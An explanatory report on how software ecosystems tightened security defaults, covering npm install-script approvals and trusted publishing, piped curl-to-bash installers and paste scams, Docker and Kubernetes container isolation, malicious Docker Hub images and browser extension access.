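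Another participant, AllanOricil, objected that a package's scripts can change after a user has approved it, and wanted each approval to apply to a script's exact contents. JamieMagee answered that npm's approvals could already cover a single version of a package, and that npm checks each version's contents against a stored fingerprint. Approving scripts individually would force users to review everything again at every update, and they would start approving scripts without reading them. AllanOricil then gave an example that this answer doesn't cover. An approved script can download a program from a fixed web address, and whoever controls that address can replace the program without changing the package.

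### What still runs

Checkmarx's *npm v12 Lifecycle Script Limits* demonstrates the main gap with a few lines of code. Anything at the top level of a package's main file, outside any function, runs as soon as a program loads the package. An attacker can move the code for the same theft from `postinstall` to that file, and npm 12 will install the package without a warning. The theft then happens when someone runs the program, which for most developers is soon after installing.

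Approved packages are another gap. A popular package with a legitimate install script will be on many allowlists. If the approval covers all versions, an attacker who takes over the package can add a script that runs automatically at install, as it would have under the old default. A single command, `npm approve-scripts --all`, approves everything a project has installed, and Noelle Murata, an engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, expects approval fatigue to lead people to use it. The command that lists pending scripts shows what each one would execute, but not which files it reads or whether it contacts the network, so even a careful user has little information for deciding what to approve.

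More of these decisions will also fall to AI agents. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that the security firm Bloom found agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and up to 350 on a developer's. Bloom sells protection against the risks from these installs, so its figures may not hold for companies in general.

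Attackers were looking for ways around script checks before July 2026. One group included a small `binding.gyp` file, which made npm start a compilation step automatically even though `package.json` listed no script. This got past scanners that looked only for listed scripts. npm 12 blocks this automatic step as well.

Six days after npm 12's release, an attacker compromised the packages of AsyncAPI, a project for describing how programs exchange messages. Microsoft (2026) found that the five malicious versions contained no install scripts and ran when a program loaded them. The code gave the attacker remote control of the machine, though the parts for stealing passwords and spreading further were switched off. In September an attacker similarly compromised dforge-mcp, a tool server for AI agents. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that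 the malicious code started when the user launched the server, so people who had only installed it were safe. The security firm CloudSEK found no evidence that the attack had succeeded against any organisation.

The evidence that these two cases were a reaction to npm 12 is much weaker than the evidence that attackers switched from macros to shortcut files because of Microsoft's announcements. Microsoft does call the absence of install scripts deliberate, but as a way of avoiding scanners, and it draws no connection with the new default. In mid-July most potential victims were probably still using older versions of npm, on which install scripts still worked. Ten months earlier, the chalk and debug attackers had already used code that runs on loading. Proofpoint could compare hundreds of email campaigns before and after a change, but two attacks are too few for a similar comparison.

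### Controlling who can publish

Install scripts determine what happens after a malicious package version reaches the registry. Other changes make it harder to publish one, and most of these came earlier because they inconvenience thousands of publishers rather than millions of users.

**Two-factor login** requires a second proof of identity besides the password. npm made it mandatory for the maintainers of its 100 most depended-on packages in February 2022 and extended the rule to other high-impact packages later that year. PyPI has required it of everyone who manages a project since January 2024. These rules did not prevent the chalk and debug attack. A one-time code does not protect an account if the maintainer types it into an attacker's fake login page, and in its alert on Shai-Hulud, CISA recommends login methods that resist phishing. In June 2026 npm also began freezing important accounts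 for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code, which gives the real owner time to notice.

Tokens bypass two-factor login because they are meant to let programs publish unattended. Shai-Hulud spread with stolen tokens, so no login rule would have stopped it. In December 2025 npm revoked its older type of token, which never expired, and set a 90-day limit on the remaining tokens that can publish. In July 2026 GitHub announced that tokens that skip two-factor checks would lose the ability to change accounts and package maintainers in early August and, around January 2027, the ability to publish directly.

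**Trusted publishing** removes the need to store a publishing token. A maintainer tells the registry which build process in which repository may publish a package. When that process runs, it proves its identity with a credential that expires within minutes, so a thief who searches the machine later finds no usable publishing credential. PyPI introduced the method in 2023 and npm in July 2025, and according to GitHub, the main registries for .NET, Ruby and Rust also support it. Trusted publishing also creates a provenance record.

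The AsyncAPI and dforge-mcp attacks both went through trusted publishing and produced valid provenance. In each case the attacker had gained the ability to change the project's source code, and the project's own release process published the result. For dforge-mcp, three altered lines made any change to the main branch start a release. CloudSEK commented that "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest." The pnpm rule that Santos-Grueiro tested, which refuses releases with weaker evidence than earlier ones, would not have refused either release.

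Trusted publishing had its own flaw. npm identified a repository by its name rather than its permanent ID number, so someone who obtained a name that a project had given up could have published in its place. Bloom found more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over 10 million downloads in total. GitHub fixed the flaw on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported it.

**Staged publishing**, which npm added in May 2026, is a better defense against attacks like the one on AsyncAPI. The build process can only submit a new version, and a person must approve it with two-factor login before anyone can install it. An attacker who controls the source code would still need that approval. But staged publishing is opt-in, and it prevents the full automation that many maintainers want from their build processes.

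Maintainers mostly complain about lock-in and extra work, such as replacing tokens every 90 days. Trusted publishing works only with certain large build services, so people who publish from elsewhere have to keep using tokens, and blog.stephane-robert.info warns that it makes the security of the whole system depend on a couple of companies. GitHub has responded by announcing the token changes months ahead, promising migration guides, and adding support for another build service, CircleCI, in April 2026. It concedes that even changes the community agrees on can break compatibility or force people to change how they work.

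A registry can tighten a default with little disruption if it measures the effect first. PyPI now refuses new files for older releases, which stops an attacker from adding a malicious file to a version people already trust. Trent describes the change in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*. PyPI estimated that this sort of restriction would inconvenience 56 of its 15,000 most downloaded projects, or about 0.4%.

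### New defaults in GitHub Actions

Many releases now start from an automated build, which gives attackers a reason to target the build service. The most common one is GitHub Actions, which runs a project's tests and releases on GitHub's servers. Anyone can propose a change to a public project, and some projects had configured Actions to run the proposed code with access to the project's passwords and tokens. An attacker could steal them by proposing a change that contained malicious code.

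In June 2026 GitHub changed the standard component that fetches code for these builds so that, by default, it no longer fetches a stranger's code in the situations attackers most often exploit. GitHub applied the change to older versions of the component too. The same month, GitHub stopped less trusted builds from writing to the storage they share with more trusted ones, which attackers had used to pass along malicious files. Restricting what a build can contact over the network would limit theft more directly, but GitHub has so far released only a preview that records connections without blocking them.

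The AsyncAPI attack began with this kind of proposed change on 14 July, weeks after the new default. It is unclear why the default didn't prevent it. The project may have locked its build to an exact earlier version of the component, which wouldn't change when GitHub changed the default. GitHub recommends locking the versions of other people's components for security reasons, so two sensible pieces of advice may conflict here. The project also had warning of the weakness, which someone had tested on 29 April. A partial fix proposed on 17 May was still awaiting review when the attack came.

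### Waiting periods

Many malicious versions are available only briefly. The chalk and debug versions were available for about two and a half hours, the axios versions for two to three, and the working malicious version of dforge-mcp was the latest release for less than 36 minutes. A tool that did not install versions less than a day old would have avoided all of them, including the two that ran without install scripts.

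| Tool | Wait before using a new version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm 11 | 24 hours | Default since April 2026 |
| Dependabot | 3 days, except for security updates | Default since July 2026 |
| npm | Chosen by the user | Optional since February 2026 |

Malware can still be discovered if everyone waits to install new versions, because the discoverers are increasingly automatic scanners, which don't wait. The security firm Aikido detected the chalk and debug attack within five minutes of publication. GitHub also scans every new version on npm, but a person checks each detection before the registry acts on it. npm receives over 30,000 packages a day, so if detections were blocked without review, a false alarm rate of 1% would block about 300 legitimate packages daily. A waiting period gives reviewers time to check detections without delaying publishers.

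A waiting period also requires no decision from the user, which may be why pnpm and GitHub could make it a default within months of the big attacks, with much less argument than over install scripts. npm has not done the same. Microsoft's advice after the AsyncAPI attack included turning on npm's optional waiting period, but npm 12 had come out the week before with that setting still off. A developer who types `npm install` can therefore get a version that a stranger published a minute earlier.

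## Piping a web script into a shell

npm can withdraw a malicious package version, because every package passes through its registry. Many developer tools skip registries and tell users to paste a command like this into a terminal:

`curl -fsSL https://example.com/install.sh | bash`

The first half, `curl`, fetches the file at that address. The vertical bar, called a pipe, passes whatever `curl` receives straight to `bash`, a shell, which runs it with the user's rights. On Windows, `irm` fetches the file and `iex` runs it in PowerShell, Microsoft's shell.

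### What can go wrong

**The server may be compromised.** An attacker who controls the server can replace the script for everyone who runs the command afterwards. The web page that displays the command is also a target. *The curl*, a guide to securing such commands, points out that install pages often load advertising and analytics code from other companies, any of which could rewrite the command. That code could also leave the visible command unchanged and alter only the text that the user copies.

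Bash starts running a piped script before all of it has arrived, so a dropped connection can cut a command short. Suppose one line is `rm -rf ~/.tool-cache`, which deletes a single folder, and the connection fails after `rm -rf ~/`. Bash then tries to delete everything in the user's home directory. Publishers can prevent this by putting all the commands inside a function and calling it on the last line, so that an incomplete script does nothing.

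**The server may send different text to a shell.** `curl` normally gives its name when it requests a file, so a server can send a clean script to browsers and a malicious one to `curl`, as *Why curl* explains. A server can also detect the pipe by its timing, as the website idontplaydarts demonstrated in 2016. The script opens with a command to wait a couple of seconds. If the user is only saving the file, the data keeps flowing. If bash is running it, bash stops reading during the wait, and the server can detect the pause and send a malicious ending. A user who reads the script in a browser and then runs the piped command may therefore run a different script from the one they read.

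**There may be no record of the script afterwards.** It doesn't have to touch the disk, and the shell's history keeps the command and the address but not the text the server sent. Elastic's attack-detection rule *Payload Downloaded by Interpreter and Piped to Interpreter* notes that attackers use this method to avoid writing files.

### Varda's defence

Kenton Varda worked on Sandstorm, a program for running web apps on one's own server. Some people dismissed the project because it installed through a piped command. In *Is curl|bash insecure?*, Varda (2015) replied that nearly all software gets the user's full rights, however people install it. Someone who refuses Sandstorm's script but installs Sandstorm another way will still be running its code a minute later. Most package managers also ran scripts from the packages they installed, often with administrator rights. Varda thought the pipe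 only made this obvious, and that anyone who wanted protection from a program needed to run it on a separate machine or virtual machine.

Whether the code really came from the developer mattered more. Sandstorm served its script over HTTPS, the encryption that stops others on the network from altering a web page. Firefox, Chrome and npm relied on the same protection for their downloads.

Varda agreed that a signature would be better still. If developers sign each release with a key kept offline, an attacker who takes over the server can't produce a valid signature. Sandstorm added an optional signed installation the day the essay came out. Users had to get the developers' keys from somewhere other than Sandstorm's server, since an attacker who controlled the server could replace the keys too.

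This is a good answer to the complaint that piping gives a script unusual power, and HTTPS protects against tampering on the network. But HTTPS doesn't protect against a compromised server, which can send an altered script over a valid connection. A signature does, provided the user saves the script, checks it and runs the saved copy. Those steps also solve the problems of dropped connections and switched text, and they leave a record of the script, but the user is then no longer piping it into a shell. Most visitors would have used the one-line command rather than the signature check, which was Varda's best protection.

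The comparison with package managers is also out of date. npm now runs install scripts only if the user allows them, and the package managers of the main Linux distributions check signatures automatically.

### Codecov

Codecov makes a service that measures how much of a program its tests exercise. In 2021, its customers' automated builds downloaded and ran a script called the Bash Uploader to send in their results. According to Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021), an attacker extracted a key from a container image that Codecov had published and used it to add a line to the script in Codecov's online storage. The line sent the attacker the build's environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords and access keys.

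Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021) dates the first alteration to 31 January. Over the next two months the malicious version was online during 108 separate periods, so two builds on the same day could have run different scripts. On 1 April a customer calculated the script's checksum, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, and noticed it didn't match the one on GitHub. Codecov fixed the script immediately and told its customers on 15 April. CISA published *Codecov Releases New Detections for Supply Chain Compromise* (2021) on 30 April.

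The checksum exposed the attack because it was stored on GitHub, away from the altered script. If it had been stored next to the script, the attacker could have changed both. Codecov had offered this check all along but documented it poorly, and later admitted that some of its own integrations with other services didn't use the check.

Customers who had kept a copy of the script could search it for the extra line. Codecov advised customers who had run the script unchecked during the two months to replace every credential in their build environment.

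Codecov then set up alerts for changes to the script, made its integrations verify the checksum, and properly documented the check. About two months after the discovery, it released a test version of a new uploader, a signed program to replace the script. Codecov had been developing the uploader for eight months, so the attack was not the only reason for the switch. Its post-mortem still describes piping `curl` to bash as very convenient but full of security problems.

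Many other projects kept their piped commands. Push Security's *InstallFix*, published in March 2026, lists Homebrew, Rust, nvm and Bun among the popular developer tools that still recommended installing this way, five years after the attack on Codecov.

### Why no default changed

GitHub could change npm's treatment of install scripts because it controls npm, but no single organization controls every step of a piped command. A website supplies the command, a browser copies it, a terminal program receives it, `curl` downloads the script and bash runs it. Different groups make these programs, and each program works as intended. `curl` has no information about which program will receive its output, and bash can't distinguish text sent by an unknown server from text produced by another program on the same machine. If `curl` stopped writing to pipes or bash stopped reading commands from them,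 many legitimate scripts would break. A publisher can change its own instructions, as Codecov did, but this protects only its own users.

Browser makers were better placed to respond to similar scams because they controlled the boxes into which people pasted code. text/plain's *Attack Techniques* (2024), by a blogger who works on Microsoft Defender, describes how scammers around 2011 took over Facebook accounts by persuading people to paste JavaScript into the address bar. Browsers began to remove the `javascript:` prefix from pasted addresses so that the code wouldn't run. Firefox and Chromium, the basis of Chrome, later blocked pasting into their developer consoles by default.

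Terminals could have had a similar check for years. Internet Explorer began attaching the source address to copied text in 2011, and Chromium and Firefox now do something similar. A terminal on Windows could read that address and treat text from the web as untrusted, much as Office does with files that carry the Mark of the Web. But almost all pastes are harmless (99.99% of them, by the blogger's rough guess), so a warning on every one would mostly annoy people.

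### Scams that ask people to paste commands

Criminals later used the same method on people who had never installed a developer tool. In a ClickFix scam, a web page shows a fake error or a fake test that the visitor is human. It copies a command to the clipboard and displays instructions to paste it into a terminal or the Windows Run dialog, which starts programs. Because victims run the command themselves, the malware avoids some of the checks that an operating system applies to downloaded apps.

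These scams appeared on Windows in early 2024 and on Macs by December 2025, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2026). Help Net Security's *Apple counters ClickFix attacks with macOS Terminal warning* cites figures from the security firm ESET, which found that ClickFix activity had grown more than sixfold by mid-2025 and that only phishing was a more common method of attack.

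In early 2026 attackers adapted the scam to the way people install real software. Push Security found copies of Claude Code's installation page that differed only in their commands, which installed password-stealing malware. Google ads placed these copies above the genuine result. The attackers didn't need to invent a fault or a test, since their victims were already looking for a command to paste. A month later Expel's *InstallFix* described such pages as commonplace. Both firms sell protection against these attacks, but the copied pages are easy to make and the habit they exploit is real. The Eclectic Light Company partly blames search engines and AI assistants for that habit, because they answer questions about Macs with commands to paste instead of directions through the menus.

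### Apple's paste warning

Apple added a warning to macOS 26.4, released on 24 March 2026. Its alert reads "Possible malware, Paste blocked" and explains that scammers often ask people to paste text into Terminal, the Mac's built-in terminal program. Apple's *Terminal and script protections* gives three conditions, all of which must hold:

- The user hasn't opened Terminal for more than 30 days.
- The Mac has no common developer tools on it.
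- The text comes from a browser, a messaging or email app, or one of a few similar programs.

The warning does not depend on the content of the pasted text. This was unclear at first because Apple published no explanation until June, and some users didn't understand why only certain commands triggered the alert. To continue, a user can click "Paste Anyway", as Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* describes.

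These conditions largely avoid approval fatigue. People who paste commands every day never see the alert, and those who see it are probably doing something unusual. But the exemption covers most developers, whose machines are the most likely to hold cloud keys and publishing tokens. They get only a second protection, which works in any terminal program. This protection tracks what a pasted command does, checks the addresses it contacts against a list of known malicious sites, and blocks known malware without offering a "Paste Anyway" button. A newly altered script on a respected project's server would probably get through, as Codecov's altered script would have.

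Apple acted less than four months after the first published report of these scams on Macs, and about two years after they appeared on Windows. It makes both the operating system and Terminal, so it could act without the agreement of website owners or the developers of `curl` and bash. Slightly earlier, in mid-February, Patrick Wardle had added an opt-in protection to BlockBlock, a free security tool. Wardle (2026) found in *No Paste for You!* that Apple's version relies on a system notification about pastes that other companies' security tools aren't allowed to receive.

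In early April the security firm Jamf reported a scam that used a link on a web page to open Script Editor, another Mac program that can run code, instead of Terminal. Apple now also scans scripts of that type for known malware. Scams involving Terminal continued too. In August Microsoft (2026) described a campaign with more than 250 web addresses, whose servers checked each visitor's browser and graphics hardware. Visitors who seemed to have a real Mac got the malicious command, while others, including many security scanners, got a blank or harmless page. These reports don't show how many people the alert has stopped, and Apple has published no figures.

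### Windows and Linux

Windows has no close equivalent. Windows Terminal asks for confirmation when pasted text contains a line break, which can make a command run before the user presses Enter. A one-line command ending in `| iex` can avoid this warning because it needn't contain a line break. Administrators can switch off the Run dialog, but it is on by default. In late August Microsoft (2026) reported on a version of ClickFix that sends victims to Windows Terminal or PowerShell instead of the Run dialog. Its many recommendations included restricting PowerShell and training staff, but not adding a paste warning.

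Linux users can choose from many terminal programs, so again no single party sets the default. Some of these programs ask for confirmation before pasting several lines. Since version 5.1, released in 2020, Bash has normally waited for the user to press Enter after a paste, even if the text contains line breaks. This prevents a hidden line break from running a command, but it doesn't protect someone who is following a scammer's instructions. No major distribution appears to have a warning like Apple's.

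| Date to record | Piped and pasted web scripts |
|---|---|
| First authoritative warning | April 2016 at the latest (the timing demonstration) |
| First serious attack | 31 January 2021 at the latest (Codecov) |
| First opt-in protection | 24 September 2015 at the latest (Sandstorm's signed installation) |
| First rival with a protective default | Not established |
| Protective default in the dominant tool | Not reached |
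| Users can no longer easily switch it off | Not reached |

Apple's alert is only a partial change, because it includes a button that allows the command. The incident lag is therefore more than 5 years and 9 months so far.

### How coding agents are installed

Anthropic's *Terminal guide for new users* tells people who have never opened a terminal to paste `curl -fsSL https://claude.ai/install.sh | bash`, or the PowerShell equivalent on Windows. Cursor's command-line agent and the open-source agent OpenCode have used the same kind of command, but OpenAI first released Codex as an npm package.

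There are safer ways to install Claude Code. Anthropic runs signed repositories for several Linux package managers, which verify the software automatically. It also publishes a signed list of checksums for the program itself, but a user who pipes the installer into a shell runs the script before checking anything against that list. The guide also links to a desktop app for people who want to avoid the terminal.

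A Mac owner who follows the terminal instructions will often meet all three of Apple's conditions: they copied the command from a browser, they never use the terminal, and their computer has no developer tools. They will then see the "Possible malware" alert, which the guide doesn't mention, and will have to click "Paste Anyway" to install the agent. The copied pages that Push Security found require the same click.

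## Container images and the rights containers run with

A container is supposed to give a stranger's program fewer rights than a script piped into a shell would have. Docker, the company whose tools made containers popular, considerably tightened its default limits on what a running container may do to the machine between 2014 and 2016. Its default for which images people can start containers from has hardly changed.

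### One kernel for every container

The kernel is the core of an operating system. To open a file or send data, a program must make a request to the kernel, called a system call. Unlike a virtual machine, a container doesn't have its own kernel. Its programs run as ordinary processes on the host machine and make their system calls to the host's kernel. Linux separates containers with namespaces, which give a group of processes its own view of files, networks and other processes. Containers start quickly because they share the host's kernel, but a flaw in that kernel can affect all of them at once. Using containers to confine AI agents carries the same risk.

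Programs in a container normally run as root, the Linux administrator account, unless the image or the user names another account. Kubernetes (2026), the project behind the most widely used system for running containers across many machines, explains why this matters: to the kernel, root inside a container is also root on the host. The namespaces hide the host's files, but a program that gets past them, through a kernel flaw or a careless setting, has an administrator's identity on the other side. (On Macs and Windows PCs, Docker's desktop product runs containers inside a Linux virtual machine, which puts another barrier in the way.)

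### From forbidden privileges to allowed ones

Linux divides root's power into capabilities, such as changing the clock or loading new code into the kernel. Docker can therefore give a container's root account only some of them. Until May 2014, it withheld a fixed list of dangerous capabilities and granted all the others.

In June 2014, the researcher Sebastian Krahmer demonstrated a gap in the list. A container normally can't open the host's files because their paths don't exist inside it. But one of the capabilities Docker had left in place let a program open files by number instead of by path. Krahmer's program opened the top folder of the host's disk, which is number 2 on most systems, and searched down from there for a target file, such as the host's password file.

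Docker changed its default before Krahmer published the program on 18 June. In the email thread *docker VMM breakout*, Jorm (2014) passed on a Red Hat colleague's analysis that Docker had reversed its method between 23 and 28 May, so that it now removed every capability and gave back only those on a short list. Docker 1.0, which included the change, came out about a week before the program did. Docker's developers had told Krahmer only that they had changed "something" in this area. The new list thus seems to have blocked an attack that they didn't have in mind, which is the main argument for listing what is allowed rather than what is forbidden.

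Even with the new default, Docker said it did not claim that its software, as installed, was suitable for containing untrusted programs with root privileges (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Docker containers spring a leak*, 2014). Walsh (2014), also of Red Hat, wrote more bluntly in the same email thread that "CONTAINERS DO NOT CONTAIN." Amazon and Google apparently agreed, since SiliconANGLE reported that their clouds allowed only one Docker container per virtual machine. Docker advised users to add one of Linux's optional access-control systems, AppArmor or SELinux, and to keep mutually untrusted containers on separate machines.

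### The system-call filter

Docker 1.10, announced on 4 February 2016 (Docker, 2016), added a second limit using seccomp, a Linux feature that checks each system call a program makes against a list. Docker's default list leaves out about 44 of more than 300 calls, according to its documentation, and a program that tries one of them gets a "permission denied" error. The call that Krahmer's program used is among the 44.

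The developers chose the list so that few people would notice it. Docker described the aim as "a usable default without being overly restrictive", and jessfraz (2016), in *How to use the new Docker Seccomp profiles*, asked people to test the filter before release to confirm that "your containers work as before". Many of the blocked calls needed capabilities that Docker had already removed, so blocking them again broke nothing. It also meant that an attacker who got around one limit would still face the other. Anyone who needs a blocked call can supply a different list or turn the filter off with one option.

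A filter like this needs maintenance, and a hurried change can go wrong. On 29 April 2026, researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw in Linux kernels since 2017. The kernel keeps recently read files in a memory cache that all containers share with the host. Copy Fail let an ordinary program alter the cached copies, so a program in one container could change what the host and other containers read. The attack needed an unusual type of socket (a communication channel) that Docker's filter allowed, and many Linux distributions had no fix ready.

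Docker (2026) reports that it responded by blocking that type of socket, but programs could still create one through an older system call whose arguments the filter couldn't inspect. Docker therefore blocked the older call completely, assuming few programs still used it. That cut off networking for many 32-bit programs, including game servers. The next version restored the call and instead blocked the socket through AppArmor and SELinux, which can check the type of socket a program is creating. Hosts running neither system remained exposed through the older call until their kernels were updated.

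### Root inside the container

The weakness Walsh pointed to remains. A user namespace fixes much of it by translating user numbers, so that root in the container is, say, user 100,000 on the host and has no special rights there. Docker said it would support user namespaces "soon" in its 2014 statement, which is preserved in full in Nexus Decode's *Docker Container Breakout* (2014). It added support twenty months later, in version 1.10, but its documentation still lists the feature as "not enabled by default".

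Rootless mode goes further by running Docker's background program, the daemon, without root privileges, but users have to choose this mode too. The daemon normally runs as root, so anyone who can send it commands can start a container with the host's whole disk attached and change any file on it.

Flaws in the software around the kernel also make it important whether root in a container is root on the host. The security team Dragon Sector (2019) tried to take over a host from a container with default or even hardened settings, and found that a malicious image could do it through a flaw in runc, the component that Docker uses to start containers and run commands in them. Both the capability list and the system-call filter were in place by then.

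User namespaces have been slow to spread partly because of file ownership. If root in the container becomes user 100,000 on the host, it can no longer write to files that belong to root. Kubernetes at first dealt with this by changing the recorded owner of every file on an attached disk, which was very slow for large disks. Newer Linux kernels translate ownership when they attach the disk, without changing the files. With that problem solved, the Kubernetes project declared its support for user namespaces finished in April 2026, ten years after the first proposal. User namespaces are still off unless someone adds `hostUsers: false` to the configuration of a pod, the group of one or more containers that Kubernetes starts together.

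### Kubernetes and the permissive default

A program that Docker would run with a system-call filter runs without one on a standard Kubernetes cluster, as Tenable warns administrators in *4.2.14 Ensure that the --seccomp-default parameter is set to true*. The Kubernetes project justified this by backward compatibility in *Enable seccomp for all workloads* (2021), but thought the gap should be closed in the long term.

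Kubernetes' *KEP-2413* (2021), titled "Enable seccomp by default", proposed closing this gap with a switch that administrators could turn on one machine at a time, because existing programs might use blocked calls and fail. The switch became stable in version 1.27, but the default did not change. The plan notes that no filter applies "unless configured", and Kubernetes' *Restrict a Container's Syscalls with seccomp*, written for the 2026 version 1.36, still tells administrators to enable the switch on each machine.

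Something similar happened with the rules on what pods may request. Kubernetes 1.0, released in July 2015, did almost nothing to stop a user who could create a pod from requesting full control of the machine it ran on. The project added Pod Security Policies (PSP) in 2016 to let administrators restrict such requests, but a design flaw kept them optional. Once an administrator switched the system on, it rejected every pod that no policy allowed, so enabling it everywhere would have broken clusters whose owners had written no policies. It also had no trial mode to show what would break. Sable (2021), in *PodSecurityPolicy Deprecation*, concluded that it was "impossible for PSP to ever be enabled by default", and added that nearly everyone who tried it found it confusing.

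Kubernetes removed PodSecurityPolicy in version 1.25. According to Kubernetes' *PodSecurityPolicy* (2022), experience had shown that most users needed only two or three policies, so the project defined three Pod Security Standards. Privileged has no restrictions. Baseline blocks the more dangerous requests but accepts a pod that asks for nothing special. Restricted follows current security advice. The replacement can also log violations or warn about them without blocking anything.

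Sable expected that the replacement could eventually be active by default. The component that enforces the standards has been on by default since version 1.23, but Kubernetes' *Enforce Pod Security Standards by Configuring the Built-in Admission Controller* gives its default level as Privileged, so it enforces nothing until an administrator picks another level. A stricter default is practical for at least some users. Talos, a Linux system built to run Kubernetes, enforces Baseline from the start, although Talos' *Pod Security* says that some monitoring and storage programs need an exemption.

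| Protection | Docker's default | Kubernetes' default |
|---|---|---|
| System-call filter | On since February 2016 | Off; administrators enable it on each machine |
| Container root has no special rights on the host | Off; users can choose user namespaces or rootless mode | Off; users enable it for each pod |
| Limits on requests for full control of the host | None for anyone who can give the daemon orders | None until an administrator sets a stricter level |

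### Malicious images on Docker Hub

Docker Hub is the largest public registry of images, and nearly anyone can upload to it, as with npm. In May 2017 someone created an account there named docker123321. It came to hold 17 images with hidden software that used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency for the attacker. Users were complaining about the images by August 2017, CyberScoop reported, and the security firms Sysdig and Fortinet published warnings in 2018. Docker removed the images on 10 May 2018, about a week after Fortinet's report.

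By then the images had about 5 million pulls, or downloads, but many of these probably came from the attackers themselves rather than from people they had fooled. Kromtech's *Cryptojacking invades cloud* (2018) explains that attackers looked for Kubernetes systems left open to the internet and made them pull the images automatically. Threatpost notes that the researchers couldn't tell how often anyone used the images. The earnings are also uncertain. Threatpost puts them at $90,000 in 30 days, while *Docker Hub deletes 17 images with cryptocurrencies mining malware* (2018), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the same sum without the 30-day period.

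Docker's limits on containers could not have prevented this. A miner needs processor time and a network connection, and a default container has both, so the miner does not need to escape to the host.

Removing one account didn't end the problem. According to SoS-VO's *Malicious Docker Cryptomining Images Rack Up 20M Downloads*, Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, later found at least 30 mining images in ten accounts, with 20 million pulls and earnings of around $200,000. There were probably more, because Unit 42's scanner could recognise only simple miners. Morag (2025) was still writing about such images in December 2025, in *Cryptomining Supply-Chain Abuse on Docker Hub*.

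### Docker Content Trust

In 2015, two years before docker123321 appeared, Docker introduced Docker Content Trust, a way to check where images came from. It let a publisher sign a tag, which is a label such as `latest` that identifies a version of an image. Users who set `DOCKER_CONTENT_TRUST=1` could then pull only signed tags. For everyone else, according to Docker's documentation, "nothing about how they work with Docker images changes".

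Ten years later, fewer than 0.05% of pulls from Docker Hub used it. Docker (2025) gave this figure on 29 July 2025, when it announced that it would retire the system. Docker also said that use had declined significantly, but no peak figure is available. The measure counts pulls, not people, so build servers that pull the same image all day weigh heavily in it.

The retirement caused the most trouble for the few users who had opted in. The certificates for the signatures on Docker's own Official Images began to expire on 8 August 2025, and users' copies of Docker had stored the old certificates in a way that made them impractical to replace. Pulls of those images then began to fail for people who had the signature check on, and Docker's workaround was to turn the check off. Docker scheduled the final shutdown of the signing service for 8 December 2026, after several brief planned outages to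 alert anyone still using it.

Content Trust would have done little against docker123321 in any case. A signature shows who published an image and that nobody has altered it since, but a criminal can easily sign a malicious image. Signing helps when an attacker replaces an image from a publisher the user already trusts.

### Newer signatures and hardened images

Docker now points publishers to newer signing tools such as Cosign, part of the Sigstore project. A publisher using Cosign logs in with an existing account and gets a short-lived certificate, rather than looking after signing keys for years as Content Trust required. npm's trusted publishing replaces stored tokens in a similar way. The registry keeps the signature next to the image, so nobody has to run a separate signing service.

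This makes signing easier, but somebody still has to check the signatures. A company that wants to block unsigned images from its Kubernetes clusters has to install and configure another tool, such as Kyverno. Users can also request an image by its digest, a fingerprint of its contents, instead of by its tag. That guarantees the same image every time but doesn't prove who made it.

Docker has also tried to supply safer images itself. In May 2025 it launched Docker Hardened Images, a paid product whose images contain as little software as possible, and on 17 December 2025 it made more than 1,000 of them free (Docker, 2025). They come with signatures, provenance and a list of components, and Docker rebuilds them when researchers find new flaws. Developers get these benefits by changing the name of the image their project builds on, without learning a signing tool. But they have to make that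 change themselves, and Docker will still download any stranger's image on request.

| Date to record | What a container may do (Docker) | Where images come from |
|---|---|---|
| First authoritative warning | 18 June 2014 at the latest | May 2018 at the latest (Fortinet) |
| First serious attack | Not established | 10 May 2018 at the latest (docker123321) |
| First opt-in protection | Not established | 2015 (Docker Content Trust) |
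| First rival with a protective default | Not established | Not established |
| Protective default in the dominant tool | 4 February 2016 for the system-call filter; not reached for root's identity | Not reached |
| Users can no longer easily switch it off | Not reached; one option removes the filter | Not reached |

The warning lag for the filter is about 1 year and 7 months. Counting from the same warning, the lag for root's identity on the host is more than 12 years and 5 months so far. The incident lag for images is more than 8 years and 6 months so far. No breakout in the first column counts as a serious attack, because Krahmer's program and Dragon Sector's were both demonstrations. Docker added its filter before any known disaster.

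### Why the filter became a default and signing did not

Signing failed as an option because people ignore optional protections, as most projects did with Dependabot's waiting period. But Docker could have made signing the default, as it did with the filter, and it is more useful to ask why it didn't.

Docker could write the filter's list, test it and ship it in an update without image publishers or users having to do anything. Signing required both groups to act. Publishers had little reason to manage keys while almost nobody checked signatures, and users who turned the check on lost access to every unsigned image. If Docker had refused unsigned images by default in 2015, most of Docker Hub would have stopped working. Pod Security Policies had the same defect because they also rejected anything not yet approved.

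Signing can work as a default where one organisation controls both the signing and the checking, as the main Linux distributions do with their packages. Docker controlled both for its Official Images, and could have checked those automatically without checking the rest of Docker Hub. It is unclear why it didn't, though the trouble with the expiring certificates suggests that the system wasn't robust enough to impose on everyone.

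A limit may stay off by default even if most programs would never notice it. Kubernetes had the same kind of filter available, in some cases with nearly the same list, and left it off. Age may explain part of the difference. Docker added its filter less than two years after version 1.0. Kubernetes took up the idea in 2021, almost six years after its own 1.0, when companies were running many programs on it that nobody had tested with a filter. With so many programs, a filter that was unlikely to break any particular one was almost certain to break some.

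## Browser extensions

Between 2014 and 2018, browser makers closed most of the ways an unapproved extension could get into a browser, but an approved extension can still get access to every page its user opens. Docker takes nearly the opposite approach, limiting what a stranger's container may do while still letting people start one from almost any image.

### What an extension can read and change

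Every extension contains a file called `manifest.json`, which lists the permissions and website access the extension requests. Ad blockers and password managers typically request access to all websites, because they have to work wherever the user goes.

A browser normally keeps websites apart, so a script on a news site can't read the bank page in the next tab. *Manifest V3 Unveiled* (Pantelaios and Kapravelos, 2024) explains that extensions can bypass this separation. An extension with access to all sites can run its own script inside each page, where the user has often already logged in. The script can read whatever the page shows, copy a password as the user types it, or change the account number in a payment form. HTTPS doesn't prevent this, because it only encrypts data travelling between the browser and the site.

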